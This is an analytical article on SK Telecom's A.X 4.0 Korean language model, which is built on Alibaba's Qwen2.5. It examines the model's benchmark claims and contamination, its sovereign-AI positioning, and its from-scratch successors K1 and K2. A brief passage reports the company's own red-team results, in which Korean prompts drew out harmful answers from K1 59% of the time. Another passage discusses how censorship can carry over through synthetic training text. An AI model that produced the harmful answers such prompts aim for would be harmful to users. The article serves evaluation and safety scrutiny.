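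SK Telecom published all these scores itself and doesn't explain how it got the other models' scores. In a file that comes with the model, A.X 4.0's KMMLU and MMLU results are labeled "chat CoT". CoT stands for "chain of thought", which means that the model wrote out steps before choosing an answer. Writing out steps can change a score a lot. In *Expanding Foundational Language Capabilities in Open-Source LLMs through a Korean Case Study*, GPT-4o scores 64.11 on KMMLU when it answers directly after five sample questions. SK Telecom gives it 72.51, and that difference of 8.4 points is larger than A.X 4.0's lead of 5.8.

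If SK Telecom tested both models in the same way, its comparison is still fair. But A.X 4.0's 78.32 isn't comparable to direct-answer scores from other papers, and there is no published direct-answer score for A.X 4.0. A company that wants one-word answers, for instance to sort customer messages, can't tell from these figures which model would do better.

Chance matters much less on a test this long. The standard error of a score, the typical size of its random error, is about

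√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. For A.X 4.0 on KMMLU this is 0.2 points, so luck can't explain a lead of 5.8. CLIcK has only about 2,000 questions, which gives an error of about 0.8 points for each model. The lead of 3.3 points there is probably more than luck, but a different choice of questions could shrink or reverse it. Chae and colleagues found GPT-4o 32 points ahead of Qwen2-72B, Qwen2.5's predecessor, on their smaller Korean set. In SK Telecom's CLIcK results, GPT-4o leads Qwen2.5-72B by only eight.

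KMMLU has known faults. Its questions came from websites where people had uploaded old exams. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o check the whole test and found errors in 7.66% of the questions, including unclear wording, missing references and answers given away in the question. They also found that 5.46% of the test overlaps with KMMLU's training questions and 1.88% appears in FineWeb2, a public collection of web text used to train models. A model may therefore have seen some of the answers during training.

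These faults probably don't explain A.X 4.0's gain. Hong and colleagues built a cleaned version, KMMLU-Redux, with 2,587 questions from technical qualification exams. They removed faulty and duplicate questions by hand, and also dropped questions that most of a group of small models could answer. Models ranked almost the same on both tests, with a rank correlation of 0.995 (1 would mean an identical order). A.X 4.0 gained 15.4 points over Qwen2.5-72B on the cleaned version, more than on the original. That figure may be somewhat too high, because one of the small models was a Qwen2.5 model, and the filter may have removed questions that the whole Qwen2.5 family tends to get right.

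A.X 4.0 is less likely to have seen the questions in KMMLU-Pro during training, since they come from the most recent exams and Hong and colleagues found none of them in FineWeb2. The model's gain is largest on this test. But the Korean government publishes these exams, and they could have been online when SK Telecom trained the model, so its unpublished training text may contain some of the questions. SK Telecom has since acknowledged the general problem in the *A.X K1 Technical Report*, which says it chose several tests with contamination and over-optimisation in mind, particularly for Korean.

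SK Telecom doesn't seem to have understated its competitors' scores. It reports 71.17 on KMMLU-Redux and 64.40 on KMMLU-Pro for Qwen3-235B, about two points higher than the 69.54 and 62.12 that Hong and colleagues at LG measured for the same model without reasoning. That difference is small next to A.X 4.0's eight-point lead over Qwen3 on KMMLU-Pro. LG had no reason to inflate Qwen3's scores, so the close match is the best available sign that SK Telecom's tests were sound.

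Even an accurate KMMLU-Pro score doesn't mean that A.X 4.0 could pass the exams. Most of the licences require an average of 60% and at least 40% in every subject. GPT-4.1 scored 72.99 and passed 10 of the 14 exams, while DeepSeek R1 scored 71.33 and passed only 7. Both scores are close to A.X 4.0's. Most models failed in law and accounting, so a law firm should test A.X 4.0 on its own kind of question before relying on it.

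### Outside tests have looked only at mathematics

Two outside groups have tested A.X 4.0, both on difficult mathematics, and it did badly in both.

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses 339 problems from ten years of the Korean university entrance exam. It replaces the multiple-choice options with short answers so that models can't guess. Park, Kim and Kim work at NAVER Cloud, a competitor of SK Telecom, and at the university KAIST.

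| Model | Correct when allowed to show working | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| A.X 4.0 | 20.1% | 1,873 |
| A.X 4.0 Light | 14.2% | 1,002 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | 15.0% | 691 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 39.8% | 2,396 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 49.6% | 4,274 |

An Alibaba model with about one-eighteenth as many parameters as A.X 4.0 solved more than twice as many problems, and wrote more than twice as much. GPT-5.1 reached 93.2% when it could reason at length, but did worse than A.X 4.0 when it couldn't. The test therefore mostly rewards models trained to write long solutions, and A.X 4.0 never got its reasoning version.

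The text models received only the text of each problem, although 84 of the 339 include a figure. Light did better, at 22.7%, when prompted to give only the answer, apparently because it wrote several hundred tokens anyway. Park and colleagues didn't test Qwen2.5, so their results can't show whether SK Telecom's training helped or hurt.

A team at Sogang University reported similar results in December 2025. According to Asia Business Daily's *Korean AI Models Asked to Solve CSAT Math Problems*, the team gave ten models 20 hard entrance-exam questions and 30 essay questions from Korean, Indian and Japanese exams. A.X 4.0 scored in the 20s out of 100, even though the team let the Korean models use the programming language Python. Upstage's Solar Pro 2 scored 58, and five foreign models scored between 76 and 92. The comparison shows how far A.X 4.0 was behind the best models at the end of 2025,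 but it is weak evidence of how good A.X 4.0 was for its time, because the foreign models included the newer GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Neither test bears on the claim about Korean knowledge, and other outside tests of Korean haven't included A.X 4.0. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a test of short factual questions, covers open models below 70 billion parameters, which excludes the standard model. Light is small enough but wasn't tested. *KLEAR* (2026), which tests whether models can both recall and apply Korean knowledge, uses the later A.X K1.

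### No safety results, and an open question about political slant

None of the 18 tests in SK Telecom's table measures safety. The model cards don't report how often the models refuse dangerous requests, how easily users can bypass those refusals or whether the models produce abusive text. Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models refuse some harmful requests, but SK Telecom's further training could have weakened this behaviour, as it seems to have weakened programming ability. Chae and colleagues, who tested ten models from several countries but not A.X, concluded that developers of national models often neglect even basic safety. A company that offers A.X 4.0 to the public should run its own safety tests.

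*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese models refuse a request more often when it concerns China than when the same request concerns another country or an invented one. If Qwen2.5 learned this behavior in training, it is in the weights that A.X 4.0 was built on and may have survived SK Telecom's further training. Refusals that come from a filter on Alibaba's servers would not carry over to A.X 4.0.

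There is some evidence for both. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found only 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by eight Chinese models to answer financial questions, and the refusals depended partly on which service provided the model. A bank that runs A.X 4.0 on its own servers would avoid any filter added by such a service. But *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature inside Qwen3 itself that is linked to agreement with the Chinese government's positions. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which DeepSeek R1's censorship carried over to smaller models trained on its answers.

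The closest relative of A.X 4.0 with published results is QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba built on Qwen2.5-32B. *R1dacted* (2025) tested QwQ-32B on 10,030 politically sensitive prompts. The model clearly refused only 13, mostly about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, so outright refusals are probably rare in A.X 4.0 too. But a count of refusals doesn't measure how often a model answers by presenting one government's view as fact.

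For Korean users, the more important cases may be disputes that involve Korea, such as whether the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo belongs to Korean or Chinese history. In the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Upstage argues that a model can write fluent Korean and still take a foreign view of contested Korean issues. This is plausible, though Upstage has an interest in saying it because it sells a competing model. SK Telecom's Korean training text probably moved A.X 4.0 towards Korean views on such questions. How far is unknown, because there seems to be no published test of political slant in A.X 4.0 or any other Korean model derived from Qwen. A fairly simple test would be to ask Qwen2.5-72B and A.X 4.0 the same questions in Korean and have Korean readers compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

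## How was a Korean model with a Chinese base received?

Korean outlets mostly repeated SK Telecom's press release, and nobody prominent seems to have attacked or defended the model's Chinese base. The South Korean government did object to such models in general, and excluded models derived from foreign ones from the project it was starting for home-grown AI. SK Telecom entered that project with models trained from scratch, though it had used the A.X 4.0 models to produce part of their training text. It came first in the project's second evaluation in August 2026.

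### Little coverage beyond the press release

Asia Business Daily and AI Matters, a Korean news site, both followed SK Telecom's press release closely. Asia Business Daily's article of 3 July 2025 mentioned business use in its headline and Qwen2.5 in a subheading, just below one about beating GPT-4o. It noted that SK Telecom was also developing models from scratch for the sake of sovereign AI, and quoted only the company's Kim Ji-won. AI Matters referred readers to SK Telecom's newsroom for the original release.

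SK Telecom had disclosed the base itself, so critics had nothing to expose, but the name Qwen soon faded from the coverage. In a press release of 24 July, SK Telecom called the A.X 4 series "large-scale-trained" and said only that it had started from "open-source models". Asia Business Daily's *SKT Releases Proprietary LLM 'A.X 3.1' as Open Source* went further, calling A.X 4.0 "large-scale pretrained", and did not mention an earlier model. Financial News' *SKT unveils independently developed 'A.X 3.1'* (2025) did report that SK Telecom had used existing models. Someone who first heard of A.X 4.0 that day could easily have taken it for an entirely Korean model.

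Developers showed some interest in A.X 4.0. The llama.cpp project added its tokenizer, and at least one Hugging Face user trained a variant of Light. This is normal for a usable open-weight model and is weak evidence of how many people used it.

### The government wanted models from scratch

SK Telecom released A.X 4.0 at an awkward time, two weeks after the Ministry of Science and ICT invited teams on 20 June 2025 to build a Korean foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can adapt). The ministry planned to choose up to five teams and cut them to two through a series of evaluations, according to AI Matters' *South Korea Launches Ambitious Project to Build Homegrown AI Model Rivaling ChatGPT*. Fifteen consortia had applied by the 21 July deadline, as Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development* reported, and the ministry expected to name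 the two finalists in 2027.

Digital Today lists three rules on originality that the ministry set for the first round:

- A foreign model that a team has merely fine-tuned does not count.
- A team may not take an encoder (the part that turns input such as images into numbers) from someone else and keep its weights frozen.
- The team must develop the model itself from scratch, from the design through to pretraining.

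SK Telecom could have argued that A.X 4.0 met the first rule, because it gave the model a new tokenizer and trained it on large amounts of text, which is more than simple fine-tuning. But the model would not have qualified under the third rule, because Alibaba did the original pretraining and SK Telecom seems to have kept Alibaba's network design. SK Telecom did not enter A.X 4.0.

The exact meaning of "from scratch" had not been settled after the first round. The government said it would define the term more closely after hearing from academic and industry experts, according to Digital Today's *government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project*.

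### How sovereign is an adapted model?

People who argue about sovereign AI often mean different kinds of control. A company may want to keep its data in the country, or be sure that nobody can switch off its model. A government may also want its own industry to be able to build the next model without foreign help.

SK Telecom has a good case on the first two. Its Korean text stayed in the company during training, and a bank that has installed the model can keep running it even if Alibaba stops publishing models. Starting from Qwen2.5 also saved computing. By comparison, SK Telecom's first very large model trained from scratch took about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. Kim Tae-yoon, who heads the company's foundation model work, defended the general approach in an interview for Fierce Network's *SK Telecom's AI model push offers a blueprint for telcos seeking sovereignty*. He said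 operators can use open models "where appropriate" while they gain experience in training, fine-tuning and running models themselves.

The main objection to adapting a foreign model is that a company can only move to a better base if the foreign developer publishes one. Qwen3, for example, included no direct replacement for A.X 4.0's base. SK Telecom also did not choose Qwen2.5's design or most of the training text, and it can't inspect that text. Alibaba's licence still applies to the 72-billion-parameter model.

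Korean start-ups have used this argument to promote themselves. According to Digital Today, Trillion Labs, which wanted to join the state project, stressed that it handles the whole process from design to training and does not rework open models. It did not name A.X 4.0.

The claim of data sovereignty is true, but it is a weak reason to choose A.X 4.0, because a bank that installs the original Qwen2.5-72B on its own servers keeps its data just as private. SK Telecom added better Korean and a more efficient tokenizer, which are good reasons to prefer its model but have little to do with control. The critics are right about the ability to build the next model, and SK Telecom more or less agrees. In the 24 July release, the company describes a "dual-track strategy" in which the A.X 3 series, trained from scratch, is the sovereign AI model, while the A.X 4 series is for Korean business.

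The company was less careful five days later, when it released A.X 4.0 VL Light. Financial News quotes Kim as saying that independent technology is the core of sovereign AI, although the model he was presenting was built on A.X 4.0 Light, which was itself built on Qwen2.5.

### What did independence cost?

SK Telecom released A.X 3.1, the standard model in the line it built from scratch, on 24 July 2025, three days after the deadline for the state project. The model has 34 billion parameters, less than half as many as A.X 4.0. SK Telecom also presented its consortium that day, which included the games company Krafton, the chip designer Rebellions and two universities.

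The table compares A.X 4.0 with the models that followed, using SK Telecom's own scores. A dash means the SK Telecom reports cited here have no score for the finished model.

| Model | Parameters | KMMLU | KMMLU-Pro | CLIcK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X 4.0 (from Qwen2.5) | 72 billion | 78.3 | 72.4 | 83.5 |
| A.X 3.1 (from scratch) | 34 billion | 69.2 | – | 77.1 |
| A.X K1 (from scratch), reasoning off | 519 billion | 73.0 | 60.3 | 77.2 |
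| A.X K1, reasoning on | 519 billion | 80.2 | 68.1 | 84.9 |
| A.X K2 (from scratch), reasoning on | 688 billion | – | 80.5 | 91.6 |

SK Telecom says that A.X 3.1 reaches 88% of A.X 4.0's performance on KMMLU, which is simply 69.2 divided by 78.3. This makes the gap look smaller than it is. The questions have four options, so a model that guesses blindly gets about 25%. Counting only the points above that level, A.X 3.1 reaches 83%:

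(69.2 − 25) ÷ (78.3 − 25) ≈ 0.83

A.X 3.1 also gets about 31% of the questions wrong, compared with 22% for A.X 4.0. On CLIcK, the company claims that A.X 3.1 reaches about 90% of A.X 4.0's score, based on a score of 85.7 for A.X 4.0. The model card and the first press release give 83.5, which would make it 92%. SK Telecom doesn't explain the change, and 85.7 may be a mistake.

Still, A.X 3.1 has half the parameters of the original Qwen2.5-72B, and its KMMLU score is almost three points higher than the 66.4 that SK Telecom reports for that model. If the company tested both in the same way, it could already build a smaller model that outscored Alibaba's on Korean exam subjects. A.X 4.0, which combined Alibaba's large model with SK Telecom's Korean text, scored highest.

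### A.X K1 needed reasoning to catch up

The government chose SK Telecom's consortium as one of its first five teams, and on 28 December 2025 SK Telecom (2025) presented A.X K1. The company called it Korea's first model with more than 500 billion parameters. K1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token, so only about 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters are active at a time.

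With reasoning off, K1 scores lower than A.X 4.0 on all three Korean tests in the table, by 5 points on KMMLU, 12 on KMMLU-Pro and 6 on CLIcK. This is the fairest comparison, because A.X 4.0 has no reasoning mode. SK Telecom had both models write out steps before answering on KMMLU, so a difference in test method probably doesn't explain the gap there.

There are two likely reasons for this. A.X 4.0 uses all 72 billion of its parameters for every token, more than twice as many as K1 uses. It also had more training. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens before SK Telecom added its own, while K1 was trained on about 10 trillion. SK Telecom had only about four months to develop K1, according to the *A.X K1 Technical Report*.

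With reasoning on, K1 moves slightly ahead of A.X 4.0 on KMMLU and CLIcK but stays four points behind on KMMLU-Pro. The large gain is in mathematics, where K1 scores 89.4 on HRM8K, compared with 48.6 for A.X 4.0. A company that needed calculations had a clear reason to switch from A.X 4.0, but one that wanted quick answers about Korean law or tax did not.

K1 is also much harder to run because it needs at least 1,038 gigabytes of memory, about seven times as much as A.X 4.0. Its mixture-of-experts design reduces the computation for each token, but the server still has to hold all the parameters in memory.

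K1 nevertheless helped SK Telecom advance to the second phase of the state project. It scored 9.2 out of 10 on a benchmark from the National Information Society Agency, tying with LG AI Research for first place, according to SK Telecom's *SKT Consortium Advances to Phase 2 of Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project*. In January 2026, the ministry eliminated the teams of Naver Cloud and NC AI. It later added a start-up, Motif Technologies.

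### A.X K2 and the second evaluation

SK Telecom released A.X K2 in July 2026. With reasoning on, it beats A.X 4.0 by about eight points on both KMMLU-Pro and CLIcK. The results with reasoning off are less complete. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a KMMLU score of 78.4 for the base model, before instruction tuning. This is almost the same as A.X 4.0's 78.3, although the test method may have differed. SK Telecom took about a year to reach this level without Alibaba's weights.

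Part of K2's lead over A.X 4.0 comes from a year of general progress. In the same report, Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters and was also tested with reasoning, scores 78.4 on KMMLU-Pro and 88.4 on CLIcK, only two to three points below K2. DeepSeek-V4 Flash, another Chinese model, is even closer to K2 on those two tests and beats it on the linguistics test KoBALT by 75.3 to 73.0.

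To measure how much performance SK Telecom now gives up by not using a Chinese base, someone would have to give Qwen3.5 the same Korean training that Qwen2.5 received and compare the result with K2. SK Telecom doesn't seem to have done this. If the training added even 8 points on KMMLU-Pro, half of what it added in 2025, the adapted model would score well above K2. But the gain would probably be smaller than in 2025, because Qwen3.5 already has much more knowledge of Korea than Qwen2.5 did.

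K2 also comes with safety results, which are missing for A.X 4.0. SK Telecom wrote 224 Korean prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge the responses. With reasoning off, the prompts succeeded 59% of the time on K1 and 12% on K2. With reasoning on, K2's rate rose to 34%. This is the company's own test, but K1's 59% failure rate is a good reason not to assume that the older A.X 4.0 is safe.

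The ministry announced the result of the second evaluation on 18 August 2026. It gave up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert reviews and 25 for user reviews, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. Motif was eliminated even though its model was the strongest on benchmarks. Motif objected, and the ministry then published the totals, which are reported by 선 (2026), in *과기부, 독파모 2차 평가 점수 공개···SKT 70.6점 1위*:

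| Team | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 65.8 |

SK Telecom led by only 0.7 points, and that lead depended on the human reviews. The ministry praised K2 for mathematics and Korean, and for its use in large commercial services. K2 therefore placed first on a mixture of ability and practical use, which is reasonable for a government to reward, but it wasn't necessarily the most capable Korean model.

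The three remaining teams were to receive about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the next round, which the ministry planned for the second half of 2026. The ministry had not decided whether to continue the project after that. On 26 August, SK Telecom and Upstage were bidding against Naver Cloud and LG for more state work, building a foundation model for computer security, according to Money Today's *'Let's Create a K-Mythos'… Security-Focused Foundation Model Battle Between SKT and Naver* (2026).

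SK Telecom has also turned to its from-scratch models for the work where sovereignty matters most. It made three compressed versions of K1 for the Ministry of National Defense, which plans to use them in all branches of the armed forces. The company seems not to have released a new A.X 4 model since July 2025.

### What "from scratch" leaves out

SK Telecom used all three A.X 4.0 models to prepare training text for K1. The K1 report mostly calls them "in-house" models or describes them by type, so readers have to check its reference list to identify them.

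| Model | What it did for K1 | What K1 could pick up from it |
|---|---|---|
| A.X 4.0 Light | Rewrote Korean web pages, for example as questions and answers | Wording, and errors made in rewriting |
| A.X 4.0 | Worked with other open models to turn difficult documents into step-by-step reasoning and tasks for AI agents | Ways of reasoning, and facts the model added |
| A.X 4.0 VL Light, after fine-tuning | Extracted text from PDF files | Mainly reading errors |

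If Light rewrites a web page about Korean labour law as ten questions and answers, K1 learns to predict Light's sentences token by token, as it would from a page written by a person. If Light gets a date wrong, K1 learns the wrong date. K1 therefore picks up some of what Light learned, much of which came from Alibaba's training, even though it takes none of Light's parameters.

The K1 report says that rewriting and PDF extraction together added "trillions" of tokens. Taken literally, that is at least 2 trillion, or a fifth of the 10 trillion tokens K1 was trained on. But much of this may be human-written text that VL Light only copied out of PDFs, and the report doesn't say how much the A.X 4.0 models wrote themselves.

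SK Telecom continued the practice with K2. It generated synthetic text with "stronger open-source models" and in-house models, for which it cites A.X 4.0. One reason may be that Korean text is scarce. The company had about 1.4 trillion tokens of Korean web text for K2, compared with 9.1 trillion in English.

K1 and K2 were still built "from scratch" in the usual technical sense. They started from random parameters, and SK Telecom chose their size and trained their tokenizer. They use published design ideas from other developers, including DeepSeek, but so do many large models. The ministry's three rules, as Digital Today reports them, concern weights and development and don't mention text written by other models.

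The term leaves out where the models' knowledge came from. K1 and K2 can satisfy a country that wants to be able to train a large model by itself, but it can't be sure they are free of foreign influence, because censorship can carry over through training text, as it did from DeepSeek R1. Any such effect is probably much weaker in K1, because its training text came from many sources and the A.X 4.0 models often rewrote existing Korean pages. SK Telecom hasn't published any test of this.

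There may also be a small legal consequence. It is unclear whether Alibaba's labelling rule for models trained on Qwen's output also covers text from A.X 4.0, which is derived from Qwen. The K1 report doesn't discuss this.
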